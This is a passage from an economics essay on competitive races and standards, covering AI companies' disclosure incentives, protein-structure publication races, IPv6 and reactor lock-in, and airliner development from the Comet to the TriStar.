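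*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a single company that controls how often it publishes test results. The company publishes less just before a major release, and the public can see these quiet periods. The model has no competitors and its predictions have not yet been tested, but if companies do behave this way, a rival could treat a quiet period as a warning that a release is near.

Bobtcheff and colleagues' winner's curse could apply to safety tests. Choi and colleagues note that companies build most AI systems with similar methods, so a fault that one company finds may well exist in another's model. When a competitor delays a release, a company cannot tell whether the competitor is improving its model or has found a fault, and the possibility of a fault is a reason to test more. But Choi and colleagues describe the Bobtcheff model as an extreme case of their own, in which the risks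 are identical and whoever comes second gets nothing. AI companies that release second can still win customers, so the result that disclosure doesn't affect profits probably doesn't apply to them.

The benefits of internal use have the opposite effect. A company that believes its rivals are already doing research with stronger hidden models has a reason to speed up its own development, but not necessarily to release sooner, since it can use its new model internally too. Secrecy may therefore delay releases while speeding up development. This is a guess based on theoretical models that each leave out part of the problem, and it would be hard to test without knowing what companies had in use and what their rivals believed at the time.

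Each company would gain from seeing its rivals' progress while hiding its own, so no company has much reason to disclose its progress alone. This secrecy makes it harder for them to slow down together because, as Fudenberg and Koh show, a company can build up a lead before anyone else notices.

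## Structural biologists racing to publish protein structures

Outsiders can rarely tell how much better a rushed product would have been with more time, especially when its makers worked in secret. Structural biology is an exception. Its scientists hide their projects from each other until publication, but they leave dated records of them, and software scores the quality of the results.

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, the folded chains of amino acids that do much of the work in cells. A protein's shape helps explain what it does and helps chemists design drugs that bind to it. Most teams use X-ray crystallography. They grow crystals of the protein, aim X-rays at them, and build a model of the atoms that fits the pattern the X-rays make.

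Journals require scientists to deposit a protein structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before they publish a paper about it. Most teams do so at about the time they submit the paper. The archive keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually for two to six months, or releases it after a year if no paper appears. If two teams deposit structures of the same protein before either is public, each team finished its work without seeing the other's result.

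### What coming second costs

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these dates to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week earlier and published first. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

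On average, the losing paper received 21% fewer citations and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. Most of the gap in citations came from the journal, since papers in the same journal differed by only about 4%. Losing also affected careers. The losers' later papers received 20% fewer citations than the winners', and the gap was 34% for novices. The winner was hard to predict from a team's reputation or experience, though not entirely random, so weaker teams probably don't explain most of the difference.

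These losses are much smaller than in a winner-take-all contest. The losing paper still gets 44% of the pair's citations. A little-known lab that beats a well-known one gets only 46%, so a famous lab can lose the race and still receive more citations than the winner.

Structural biologists overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the citations they would lose. The 822 whom Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance that a rival would publish first while their own paper was under review at 27%, but it was 3% in the archive's records. They also expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner. Scientists must rely on these expectations when deciding whether to hurry.

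### How long to let a discovery mature

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models the decision to hurry. Each researcher makes a discovery at a secret time and then chooses how long to develop it, without knowing how close a rival is to publishing. More time makes the discovery more valuable, but a rival may already have made it too and publish first.

To see the trade-off, suppose that a discovery is worth *v(m)* after *m* years of development, and that a researcher who loses the race gets nothing. Let *S(m)* be the chance that no rival has published by then. The expected payoff is *S(m)* × *v(m)*. Waiting a little longer raises *v* in proportion to its growth rate, *v′/v*, and lowers *S* in proportion to the risk of losing the race, *h*. If the value is growing by 30% a year and the risk is 20% a year, waiting pays. Growth slows as the discovery matures, and the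 researcher should publish when

*v′(m)/v(m)* = *h(m)* + *r*,

where *r* is the interest rate. Without a rival, *h* is zero, and the researcher can wait until growth has fallen to *r*.

Hill and Stein (2025) adapted this model in two ways in *Race to the Bottom*. The loser keeps part of the credit, so the risk of losing matters less. Scientists also choose how much to invest in starting a project, and they invest more when the protein is more important. An important protein is worth more at every stage, but its value grows at the same percentage rate as any other's, so scientists hurry more on important proteins only because those proteins attract more competing teams.

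The size of the effect depends heavily on how much the losing team keeps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a structure reaches a share 1 − e^(−*m*) of its potential quality after *m* years, which is 63% after one year and 86% after two. The interest rate is 5%. A team has a 50% chance of having a rival working on the same protein, and the rival is equally likely to have started at any time from a year before the team to a year after. If both take equally long, the team has a 25% chance of losing, and each extra month it works adds about two percentage points to that chance.

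| Situation | Years of development | Share of potential quality |
|---|---|---|
| No possible rival | 3.0 | 95% |
| Loser gets 21% less credit than the winner | 2.4 | 90% |
| Loser gets 59% less credit | 1.7 | 82% |
| Loser gets nothing | 1.3 | 72% |

The actual loss of citations is 21%, while the expected loss is 59%. In this example, exaggerated fear causes more of the rush than the real penalty does. However, scientists care about more than citations, so the real penalty may be larger than 21%.

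### Scoring the structures

To test whether scientists really do rush important proteins, Hill and Stein needed to measure quality separately from importance. The Protein Data Bank calculates or checks several scores for each structure, including structures from before the checks existed, so authors cannot inflate them. Three went into a combined index:

- resolution, the fineness of detail in the X-ray data;
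- R-free, which measures how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it;
- the share of the protein's backbone bent at angles that are rare in real proteins.

They measured a protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would receive in three years, using only facts available before the project began, such as the type of protein, the organism and gene it comes from, and how many papers already mentioned it. The predictions explained about 18% of the variation in citation rank, so the measure is rough, but it avoids judging a project's importance by how well it turned out.

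They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th, using 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company labs, each the first of its kind. About 6% of the low-potential proteins ended in a race, and the share was almost four percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Teams typically took 1.8 years to finish a structure, but they finished the high-potential ones about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones. The quality of the high-potential structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average high-potential structure was worse than roughly three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

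The estimate of time is less reliable than the estimate of quality because it starts when the team collects its X-ray data. That leaves out growing the crystals, which is often the slowest step.

The difference in quality was still about three-quarters as large within individual scientists' work, so careless scientists choosing important proteins cannot explain most of it. The difference is large enough to matter. Chemists who design drugs need a resolution of roughly 2.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) or finer, and about 35% of these structures are not that detailed.

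### Whether important proteins are just harder

The structures of important proteins might be worse because they are harder to solve. Larger proteins are usually more difficult, so Hill and Stein adjusted for size. Size explained much of the variation in quality, but adjusting for it reduced the effect of potential by only about a tenth.

Some proteins are difficult for reasons other than size, so they also looked at structural genomics groups. Public funders pay these groups to solve a wide variety of proteins, partly to make later structures easier to find. The groups publish papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, so they have less reason to worry about rivals. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these groups too.

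Structural genomics groups and ordinary labs produced structures of similar quality for low-potential proteins. Quality fell in both as potential rose, but it fell by 0.4 standard deviations more in ordinary labs. Structural genomics groups also spent more time on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while ordinary labs spent less.

This suggests that racing accounts for more than half of the original 0.7. Hidden difficulty may account for the rest. Hill and Stein consider their estimate of 0.4 conservative because the true effect of racing is larger if the structural genomics groups also race a little. But the estimate could be too high if those groups are quicker to give up on an important protein that proves difficult, since their worst results would then be missing.

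Structures that actually ended in a race took about five months less than others but showed no statistically significant drop in quality, which fits less well with the idea that racing lowers quality. Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a poor guide to the threat scientists felt, because many who feared a rival had none. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other species, since medical uses make human proteins more competitive. Teams finished the human ones about two months sooner, with quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. This is evidence about racing only if nothing else about human proteins lowers the quality of their structures. Complexity does not seem to explain the gap, since the human proteins were, if anything, slightly less complex.

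A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was very likely and others that a rival was very unlikely. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, a difference of 3.4%. In a larger survey covering other sciences, competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in most. The questions were hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the biologists invited to the first survey replied. Still, the results agree with the archive data, and a hidden difference between proteins cannot explain them.

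### Doing the work twice

A hurried result does little harm if others can easily build on it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from over 700 bird species. If he had rushed out a survey of 350 species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work.

Improving a protein structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. Suppose a team could reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year, but rushes and publishes at 3 ångströms after six months. A second team must then work for a full year to reach 2.5. Together they take a year and a half to do what one team could have done in a year.

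Later teams close about 75% of the quality gap, measured by the best version of each protein that anyone has deposited. But the best version arrives on average 4.1 years after the first, which can delay drug research.

Hill and Stein estimate that a typical structure costs $120,000 to reproduce, and that the improved versions have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The low figure includes only repeat structures that fully improved on the original. The high figure includes every repeat, even though many may have had nothing to do with racing, so the low figure is probably closer to the cost of the race.

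### Ways to slow the race

Structural biologists once had a custom that reduced the pressure to rush. A scientist who had crystallized a protein would announce it, and other teams would usually leave the rest of the work to them. Growing the crystals depends more on luck than the other steps, so competition at that stage makes it more likely that somebody succeeds. Once one team has crystals, a second team mostly adds to the pressure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

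Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, promise not to penalize a paper because a rival's appeared shortly before. This raises the loser's share of the credit, as in the table above. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated scientists competing for discoveries and found that such protection reduces the harm from racing but doesn't remove it. Higher start-up costs for each study also helped. Faster journal decisions could lower quality, because when studies are cheaper and quicker, it is easier to rush from one to the next.

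### From proteins to products

A company developing a product faces a similar choice. The same pattern should appear wherever rivals agree on which projects are valuable, coming second is a serious disadvantage, and quality improves steadily with time. Rushing matters less if quality depends mainly on a lucky breakthrough, because extra time then makes less difference. Legal scholars have had the same worry about patents. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, explains that rewarding the first to file may encourage inventors to refine their inventions less.

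A rushed product can do more lasting harm than a rushed protein structure. Another team can redo a poor structure for a roughly known sum, and the harm falls mostly on other scientists, who can check the structure's quality scores before relying on it. Customers often have no such scores, and a product can injure people before anyone discovers the fault. An AI company that shortens its tests to beat a rival can correct its model later, but it cannot undo the harm to people who have already relied on the model.

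Companies also have a reason for caution that scientists mostly lack. A company that sells a faulty product may have to pay for repairs and lawsuits, and may lose its customers to the rival it was trying to beat. By contrast, a team that publishes a poor structure first keeps its credit even if someone else improves on it.

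## Changing a shared standard: IPv6 and the light-water reactor

Some technologies become more valuable to each user as more people adopt them, which economists call a network effect. A fax machine is useless to its only owner but becomes more useful as other people get one. By contrast, a hospital loses patients when its neighbor buys a scanner, and a scientist loses credit when a rival publishes first. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes direct network effects, as with telephones and languages, from indirect ones, where a large group of buyers attracts more sellers. A popular type of computer, for example, attracts more software.

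Network effects make it hard to leave an old standard for a better one, because nobody wants to be the only person using the new one.

### Two companies that would both like to switch

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry could get stuck with an inferior standard. They found that users will switch together if they all favor a change and know that the others do too. But if each is unsure what the others want, the change may not start even if all of them favor it.

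Suppose two companies exchange files in an old format, and a better one appears. Each can switch now or next year, but cannot switch back. If both switch, each gains its own *x*, which is negative if the new format suits it badly. If they end up with different formats, each loses 4, and the one that switched still gets its *x*.

If *x* is 1.5 for both companies and both know it, either can safely switch now. The other will follow, because 1.5 is better than losing 4.

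Now suppose each company knows only its own *x*, and the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. If one company switches now, the other will follow unless the other's *x* is below −4, which has a 30% chance. Going first is therefore worth *x* − 1.2 on average. The alternative is to wait and follow if the other goes first.

In equilibrium, a company goes first only if its *x* is at least 2. The chance that the other goes first is then 40%, so waiting is worth 0.4*x*. At *x* = 2, going first and waiting are both worth 0.8. At *x* = 1.5, going first is worth 0.3 and waiting is worth 0.6, so if both companies have an *x* of 1.5, both wait. The next year, each concludes from the other's waiting that the other is not very keen to switch, and neither ever does. This is excess inertia, which means that users switch later than is best for them as a group, or not at all.

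The same behavior can also cause a harmful change. If one company's *x* is 3 and the other's is −3.5, the first switches and the second follows because it would lose 4 by not following. Together they are worse off by 0.5. Excess momentum means switching too early, or switching when it would be better not to.

Talking beforehand solves the problem if both companies favor the change, since they can say so and switch together. But Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make inertia worse when the companies disagree. Without talking, a company with an *x* of 2.2 would go first. If it hears that the other opposes the change, the chance that the other will follow drops from 70% to 40%, and going first is no longer worthwhile. The old format then survives even if the other company would have lost only 1.

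### Newcomers and the people they leave behind

Many standards have an installed base of existing users who cannot easily switch, so a change depends on new users, who arrive gradually. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that this can prevent a switch that would be worthwhile overall (excess inertia) or cause one that is not (excess momentum). The first people to choose the new technology bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else, which discourages them. But they also ignore the harm to existing users, whose network stops growing.

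The example below uses the simplest version of their model. *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"* (2009), from a seminar at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, works through this version. One person a year chooses a product and keeps it forever. The old product is worth 1 a year to each owner for every person using it. The new product is incompatible with the old one and is worth 1 a year to each owner for every person using the new product, plus a fixed yearly bonus. The interest rate is 10%, so 1 a year forever is worth 10 today, and a benefit that grows by 1 every year is worth 100.

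| People using the old product | Yearly bonus of the new one | Value to the next buyer of the new product, if nobody follows | Value of the old product, if everyone stays | Total gain if all newcomers choose the new product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 120 | 150 | 200 |
| 20 | 28 | 280 | 300 | −1,200 |
| 20 | 35 | 350 | 300 | −500 |

When 5 people use the old product, a change would benefit the users as a whole. But a buyer will choose the old product if they expect nobody to follow, and the new one if they expect everyone to, because the new one is then worth 220, compared with 50 for the old one. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the result depends on what buyers expect.

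If 20 people use the old product and the bonus is 35, the next buyer chooses the new one whatever later buyers do. The newcomers gain 1,500 in total, but the 20 existing users lose 100 each because nobody new joins their network.

Inertia can also occur when buyers are optimistic, but in this version of the model only if the new product's value depends more than twice as strongly on its number of users as the old one's does. The first buyers would then get so little from the new product that they don't choose it, even though they expect it to have a large network later.

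### Waiting for the other to jump

Farrell and Saloner also considered a case with two existing users and no newcomers, in which each user gets a chance to switch at random times. This version can produce either a preemption game or a war of attrition.

Suppose two users each get a chance to switch about once a year, and the interest rate is 10%. Being alone on the new standard costs a user 5 a year, being alone on the old one costs 1, and each user gains 1 a year once both have switched. Going first is worth about 4.5 and following about 7.4, so each user wants the other to go first, which makes this a war of attrition. It is usually called the penguin effect, after penguins that wait for another to enter the water in case there are predators. The users may eventually switch, but later than they should.

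With different payoffs, the same two users can rush into a standard that neither wants. Suppose each loses 1 a year when both use the new standard, compared with both staying on the old one. A user alone on the new standard loses 2 a year, and a user alone on the old one loses 6. If each expects the other to switch at the first chance, the first to switch loses a total of about 10.9 and the follower about 13.2. Each therefore switches as soon as possible, which makes this a preemption game.

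### Announcing a product early

A company can influence what users expect by announcing a product before it is ready. In the second row of the table, where the bonus is 28, a buyer who expects nobody to follow stays with the old product. But if the company announces the new product two years early, and the two people who would have bought the old one wait, the old network has 18 users at launch instead of 20, and the new one starts with 2. The new product is then worth 300 to the next buyer even if nobody follows, and the old one is worth 280. The announcement makes the change certain, although the users as a whole lose from it.

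Saloner (1988), in *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*, notes that an announcement can determine whether a product succeeds. It can also help users if it keeps them from committing to an old standard just before a much better one arrives.

Farrell and Saloner assumed that announcements are true. Levy's *Vaporware* (1996) considered a company that may lie about when its upgrade will arrive. Customers who believe the lie join its network early, and the company earns more than it would if they knew the truth. But each missed date makes its next announcement less believable. Antitrust lawyers raised early announcements in cases against IBM and Microsoft. In the Microsoft case, the US Department of Justice took the position that an announcement breaks the law only if the company knows it is false and it contributes to market power. This is hard to prove because software is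 often late for innocent reasons.

### IPv6, a standard from the 1990s

A device needs a numerical address to receive data over the internet. The original system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and by the early 1990s engineers could see that the addresses would run out. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published a replacement called IPv6 in 1995 and revised it in 1998. IPv6 has 2¹²⁸ addresses, far more than anyone is likely to need. But a device with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address.

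The global supply of unassigned IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, when almost nobody used IPv6. According to Google, the share of its users who connect over IPv6 was below 1% at the start of 2012, about 10% at the start of 2016, about 30% in 2020, and close to half by early 2026. Shares of traffic can be lower. Cloudflare, which delivers data for many websites, counted a little under 30% of requests over IPv6 in 2024.

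The internet kept working because people learned to share addresses, which made the shortage much less urgent. A home router gives each device a private address and sends all their traffic through a single public one. Many internet providers now do this a second time, so hundreds of customers may share one address. Sharing makes some games and video calls less reliable, and a website that blocks one abusive user may also block many innocent ones.

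The costs and benefits of switching also fall on different people. A provider that adds IPv6 must pay for equipment, testing and staff training, and keep IPv4 running for as long as some websites lack IPv6. Most of the benefit comes when nearly everyone has switched, and everyone shares it. A provider that waits until then can avoid most of the years of running both systems, which gives it a second-mover advantage.

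Hoppe notes that network effects give firms a reason to wait until keener firms have adopted. With IPv6, the keener firms were often those without enough IPv4 addresses, while older companies with plenty of them had less to gain. The Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, which launched in 2016 and quickly gained hundreds of millions of customers, relied on IPv6 from the start, and India now has one of the highest shares of IPv6 users in the world.

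Staying with IPv4 has become more expensive. In 2011 Microsoft paid $7.5 million for about 667,000 addresses from the bankrupt company Nortel, about $11 each. By 2022 the price was above $50. In February 2024 Amazon began charging its cloud customers about $44 a year for each public IPv4 address, which gives website owners a direct reason to switch to IPv6.

The slow move to IPv6 fits the theory of excess inertia, but that doesn't prove it was too slow. Address sharing was cheap, and switching everyone in 2005 would have meant replacing a great deal of equipment that still worked. Whether the delay was excessive depends on how these savings compare with the cost of running two systems for decades and the value of the services that address sharing made impractical. The value of those services is especially hard to estimate.

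### The light-water reactor

Most nuclear power plants use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Early rivals used gas for cooling and graphite for slowing neutrons, or used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

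Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water won, though experts considered it inferior to its rivals, largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. Its reactor had to be compact, which matters much less for a power station. The same naval program built the reactor for the first large American nuclear power plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water had a large head start.

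Public money supported the industry as a whole. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) puts the Atomic Energy Commission's research at about 20% of all federal research spending just after the Second World War, and about 10% by the early 1960s. Power reactors received around 40% of the commission's research budget. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for accidents. By a highly uncertain estimate, this limit was worth at least as much through 2005 as everything the commission spent on civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972. It made it easier to order whichever reactor was ready, without favoring light water over other designs.

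From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete plants at fixed prices, several of which turned out to be far below cost. American utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967. Nearly all were light-water reactors, and many were several times larger than any commercial light-water plant then running. The utilities committed to the design before they had much evidence of how it would perform at that size or compare with mature versions of rival designs.

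The reactor only partly illustrates excess momentum, because its returns to scale came mainly from learning rather than network effects. Power plants do not need to be compatible with one another. A utility that chose light water benefited from earlier orders because manufacturers and engineers had learned from them and regulators knew the design. Its choice did not strand existing users, as buyers of the new product do in Farrell and Saloner's model. If there was harm, it was that each order added to the experience with light water and left rival designs less chance to improve, which no utility had reason to take into account.

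It is also uncertain how much better the alternatives would have been. Britain's Dungeness B, an advanced gas-cooled reactor ordered in 1965, did not produce electricity until 1983. Canada's heavy-water reactors did better and are still in use. Neither design received as much development as light water, so their records don't show how they would have done with the same head start.

### The QWERTY dispute

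Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with inferior standards. Their most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that typewriter makers arranged the letters this way in the 1870s to keep the type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within days.

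Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy study and reported that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, QWERTY typists improved about as much with extra practice as others did by switching to Dvorak. QWERTY had also become the standard in competition with other layouts. Liebowitz and Margolis added that if retraining paid for itself in days, a large employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the savings.

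That last argument is strong for typing, where one office can switch without waiting for the others, but weaker for IPv6, because no single company can collect the benefit of a worldwide change. Farrell and Klemperer ask separately whether QWERTY faced a fair test when the market settled on it and whether switching now would be worth the cost. A layout could win without a fair test and still be worth keeping. They also point out that early adopters' preferences count for more than later adopters', whether the market moves too slowly or too quickly. The reactor's most important early adopter was a navy that needed engines for submarines.

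### When it also pays to be first

Network effects make users want to adopt together, but many technologies also have a first-mover advantage. *Networks, Options and Preemption* (Mason and Weeds, 2000) gives the example of early websites. Each business benefited when others set up sites because customers got used to buying online, but the first to arrive could register the best addresses cheaply. In 1997 business.com sold for $150,000. User data may give an early AI company a similar head start.

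Mason and Weeds picture two people who each want to open a shop on the same street, where more shops attract more customers. The first to open could take the middle of the street, which delays the second shop but leads to fiercer price competition once it opens. Or the two could open at the same time at opposite ends. Mason and Weeds found that the first shop too often takes the middle when opening together would earn more in total. The opposite mistake, opening together when opening one at a time would be better, does not occur in their model. If the threat of preemption decides who goes first, the first shop also opens too early.

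The two hospitals can illustrate the same conflict. Suppose they can exchange scans, so that each earns 9 a year instead of 6 once both have a scanner. They do best by buying together in year 16, which gives each of them 54. Either could get at most 53 by buying first, so waiting together is now an equilibrium, which it was not with the original profits. Racing is also still an equilibrium, but the hospitals then buy in years 6.9 and 12 and each gets only 49.

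Uncertainty usually makes people delay an investment they cannot undo, since they may learn more by waiting. But Mason and Weeds found that adding a little uncertainty about demand can make the first mover adopt sooner if the network effect is large enough.

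## Airliners from the Comet to the 737 MAX

An airline that buys a new aircraft has to train pilots and mechanics for it, which gives it a reason to buy the same model again. A manufacturer that wins an airline's first order therefore has an advantage in later sales. But a new airliner takes years and a lot of money to develop, and a fault that its maker misses can kill hundreds of people. Governments investigate such accidents and publish what they find, so the records of these contests are unusually detailed.

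The British company de Havilland launched the first jet airliner, the Comet, when it had no close rival. McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed later brought out very similar aircraft, the DC-10 and the TriStar, within months of each other. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to catch up with an Airbus model that was already on sale.

### The first jet airliner

De Havilland built only military aircraft during the Second World War, including jet fighters. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records its chief designer's explanation that the company did not go back to conventional airliners because it thought its experience with jets could put it a step ahead. Design work on the Comet began in September 1946. The British airline BOAC and the government agreed to buy Comets in January 1947, two and a half years before the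 first one flew, so de Havilland could start preparing for production. The first passenger service left London on May 2, 1952.

To fly economically, the Comet had to be light and cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The air pumped into its cabin pressed outward at about 8 pounds per square inch, roughly 50% more than usual. Every flight pressurized the cabin and then released the pressure. Repeated loading can crack metal at a load it would easily bear once, which engineers call fatigue.

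British rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin to withstand two and a half times its working pressure and tested sections of it at double. The company and the regulator's experts believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. When engineers began to doubt this in 1952, de Havilland repeatedly inflated one of the test sections to working pressure. The metal cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurized flights, so the margin looked ample.

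### Two crashes and a water tank

On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The same aircraft had flown the Comet's first passenger service. BOAC suspended its Comet flights, and a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely. Engineers modified every part they could imagine being responsible, and flights resumed on March 23. On April 8 another Comet broke up near Naples, at about the same height, killing 21 people. The government withdrew the Comet's certificate four days later.

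Researchers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water. They pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of a flight, and bent the wings as gusts would. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin burst after the equivalent of 1,830 more, for a total of 3,060.

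The crack started at the corner of an escape hatch window. According to the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, this evidence turned the investigation toward fatigue. Meanwhile, the Royal Navy was searching the seabed off Elba with television cameras, which the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes as their first use underwater. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue beside a window for a radio aerial, where the Elba aircraft had first torn open.

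The court of inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cohen, concluded that fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft. Nobody could salvage the one near Naples, but the government told Parliament that the same cause was "at least possible" there (Hansard, 1955).

The court also explained why de Havilland's test had been misleading. Before inflating its test section 18,000 times, the company had taken it to twice its working pressure. This slightly stretched the metal at the points under the most stress, which relieved the stress there when the pressure came off. The test section was therefore more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft carrying passengers.

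A single test would have been weak evidence anyway. When the stress in the metal is high, one cabin can last at least nine times as long as another built to the same drawings. If the section that lasted 18,000 cycles had been among the strongest, the weakest cabin might have failed at 2,000. The two aircraft that crashed had made 1,290 and 900 pressurized flights.

### Haste or the limits of knowledge

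The court found that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice for its time, and did not blame it. The schedule supports this finding, since the company spent more than five and a half years on the Comet and nobody else was close to selling a jet airliner. Avro Canada flew one two weeks after the Comet's first flight in 1949, but it never entered service. De Havilland had so little competition that it had no need to hurry, so the Comet fits a preemption game poorly. The risk came mostly from the company's ambition to use a very light cabin and fly much higher than anyone else.

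The Comet's designers missed the danger of fatigue in the cabin partly because they paid it too little attention. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's 1948 novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that an airliner will crash because of metal fatigue. Aircraft designers were already testing wings for fatigue before the Comet entered service, but few thought that cabins needed the same treatment. Cohen's court also noted that designers could have made more use of existing methods for calculating stress. Farnborough estimated the stress at the edge of a window at about 43,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland's figure was 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of metal, and the company did not try to calculate the peak.

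Haste better explains the decision to resume flights in March 1954. The Air Safety Board, which advised the government, recommended that the Comet return to normal service even though it acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause. The authorities did not expect to recover much of the wreckage, yet by the end of August the navy had brought up about 70% of the aircraft by weight. Each week on the ground cost BOAC money, though the court did not say that this influenced the decision. Percy Walker of Farnborough later told the inquiry that if he had known the test results, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all," according to *Comet Inquiry* (1954) in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*.

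### What Boeing and Douglas gained

De Havilland needed four years to redesign the Comet. The redesigned Comet 4 began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, about three weeks before Pan American's Boeing 707s. De Havilland was first again, but the 707 and the Douglas DC-8 already dominated the jet market, according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*. Pan American had ordered 20 707s and 25 DC-8s in 1955. Boeing built about 1,000 of the 707 and the smaller 720, and Douglas built 556 DC-8s. De Havilland built a little over 100 Comets of all versions.

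The British published their findings, so competitors could use them. A correspondent in *Readers letters*, published by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, recalls that designers around the world rethought their methods afterward. Manufacturers began testing whole cabins for fatigue and designing them to stop cracks from spreading. Boeing dropped steel blades into pressurized fuselage sections to show that its structure could survive a tear. De Havilland's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, later recalled American manufacturers telling him that without the Comet's problems, the same thing would have happened to one of them.

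Boeing had a clear second-mover advantage, but learning from the Comet was only one reason for its success. The 707's prototype flew in July 1954, before the tank test results were public, so Boeing had settled its basic design without them. Boeing also had a US Air Force contract for a tanker based on the same prototype, and the 707 carried roughly twice as many passengers as the Comet 4. Boeing might have won the market even if the Comet had never crashed.

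### Two aircraft for one market

In 1966 Frank Kolk, an engineer at American Airlines, asked manufacturers for a wide aircraft to carry about 250 passengers on US domestic routes. McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed each proposed one, and other airlines' requirements led both companies to design three-engine aircraft of almost the same size and range.

American Airlines ordered the DC-10 in February 1968. At the end of March, Lockheed announced 144 orders for the TriStar, from Eastern, TWA and a British company that planned to resell the aircraft abroad. McDonnell Douglas might have given up, but in April United also chose the DC-10, and both companies went ahead.

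| | DC-10 | TriStar |
|---|---|---|
| First order | February 1968 | March 1968 |
| First flight | August 1970 | November 1970 |
| First passenger service | August 1971 | April 1972 |
| Number built | 446 | 250 |

Airlines would have spread the development costs over more aircraft if they had all chosen one model. They split their orders, and neither manufacturer sold enough to break even. In 1971 Lockheed told Congress that it would break even at about 200 TriStars. The economist Uwe Reinhardt pointed out in *Break-Even Analysis for Lockheed's TriStar* (1973) that this estimate left out the cost of the money tied up in the project. At an interest rate of 10%, the break-even point was closer to 500. Neither company built that many, but a single manufacturer might have, since the two together built 696 aircraft, including 60 DC-10s that served as Air Force tankers.

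This is the same kind of rent dissipation that the two hospitals would suffer if they bought their scanners at the same moment. A hospital in that example would lose only some profit, whereas Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on the TriStar and never built another airliner. The contest's costs also included the millions of dollars in bribes that Lockheed paid in Japan, where All Nippon Airways had been expected to buy the DC-10 but chose the TriStar. In 1976 Japanese prosecutors arrested Kakuei Tanaka, a former prime minister, over the payments.

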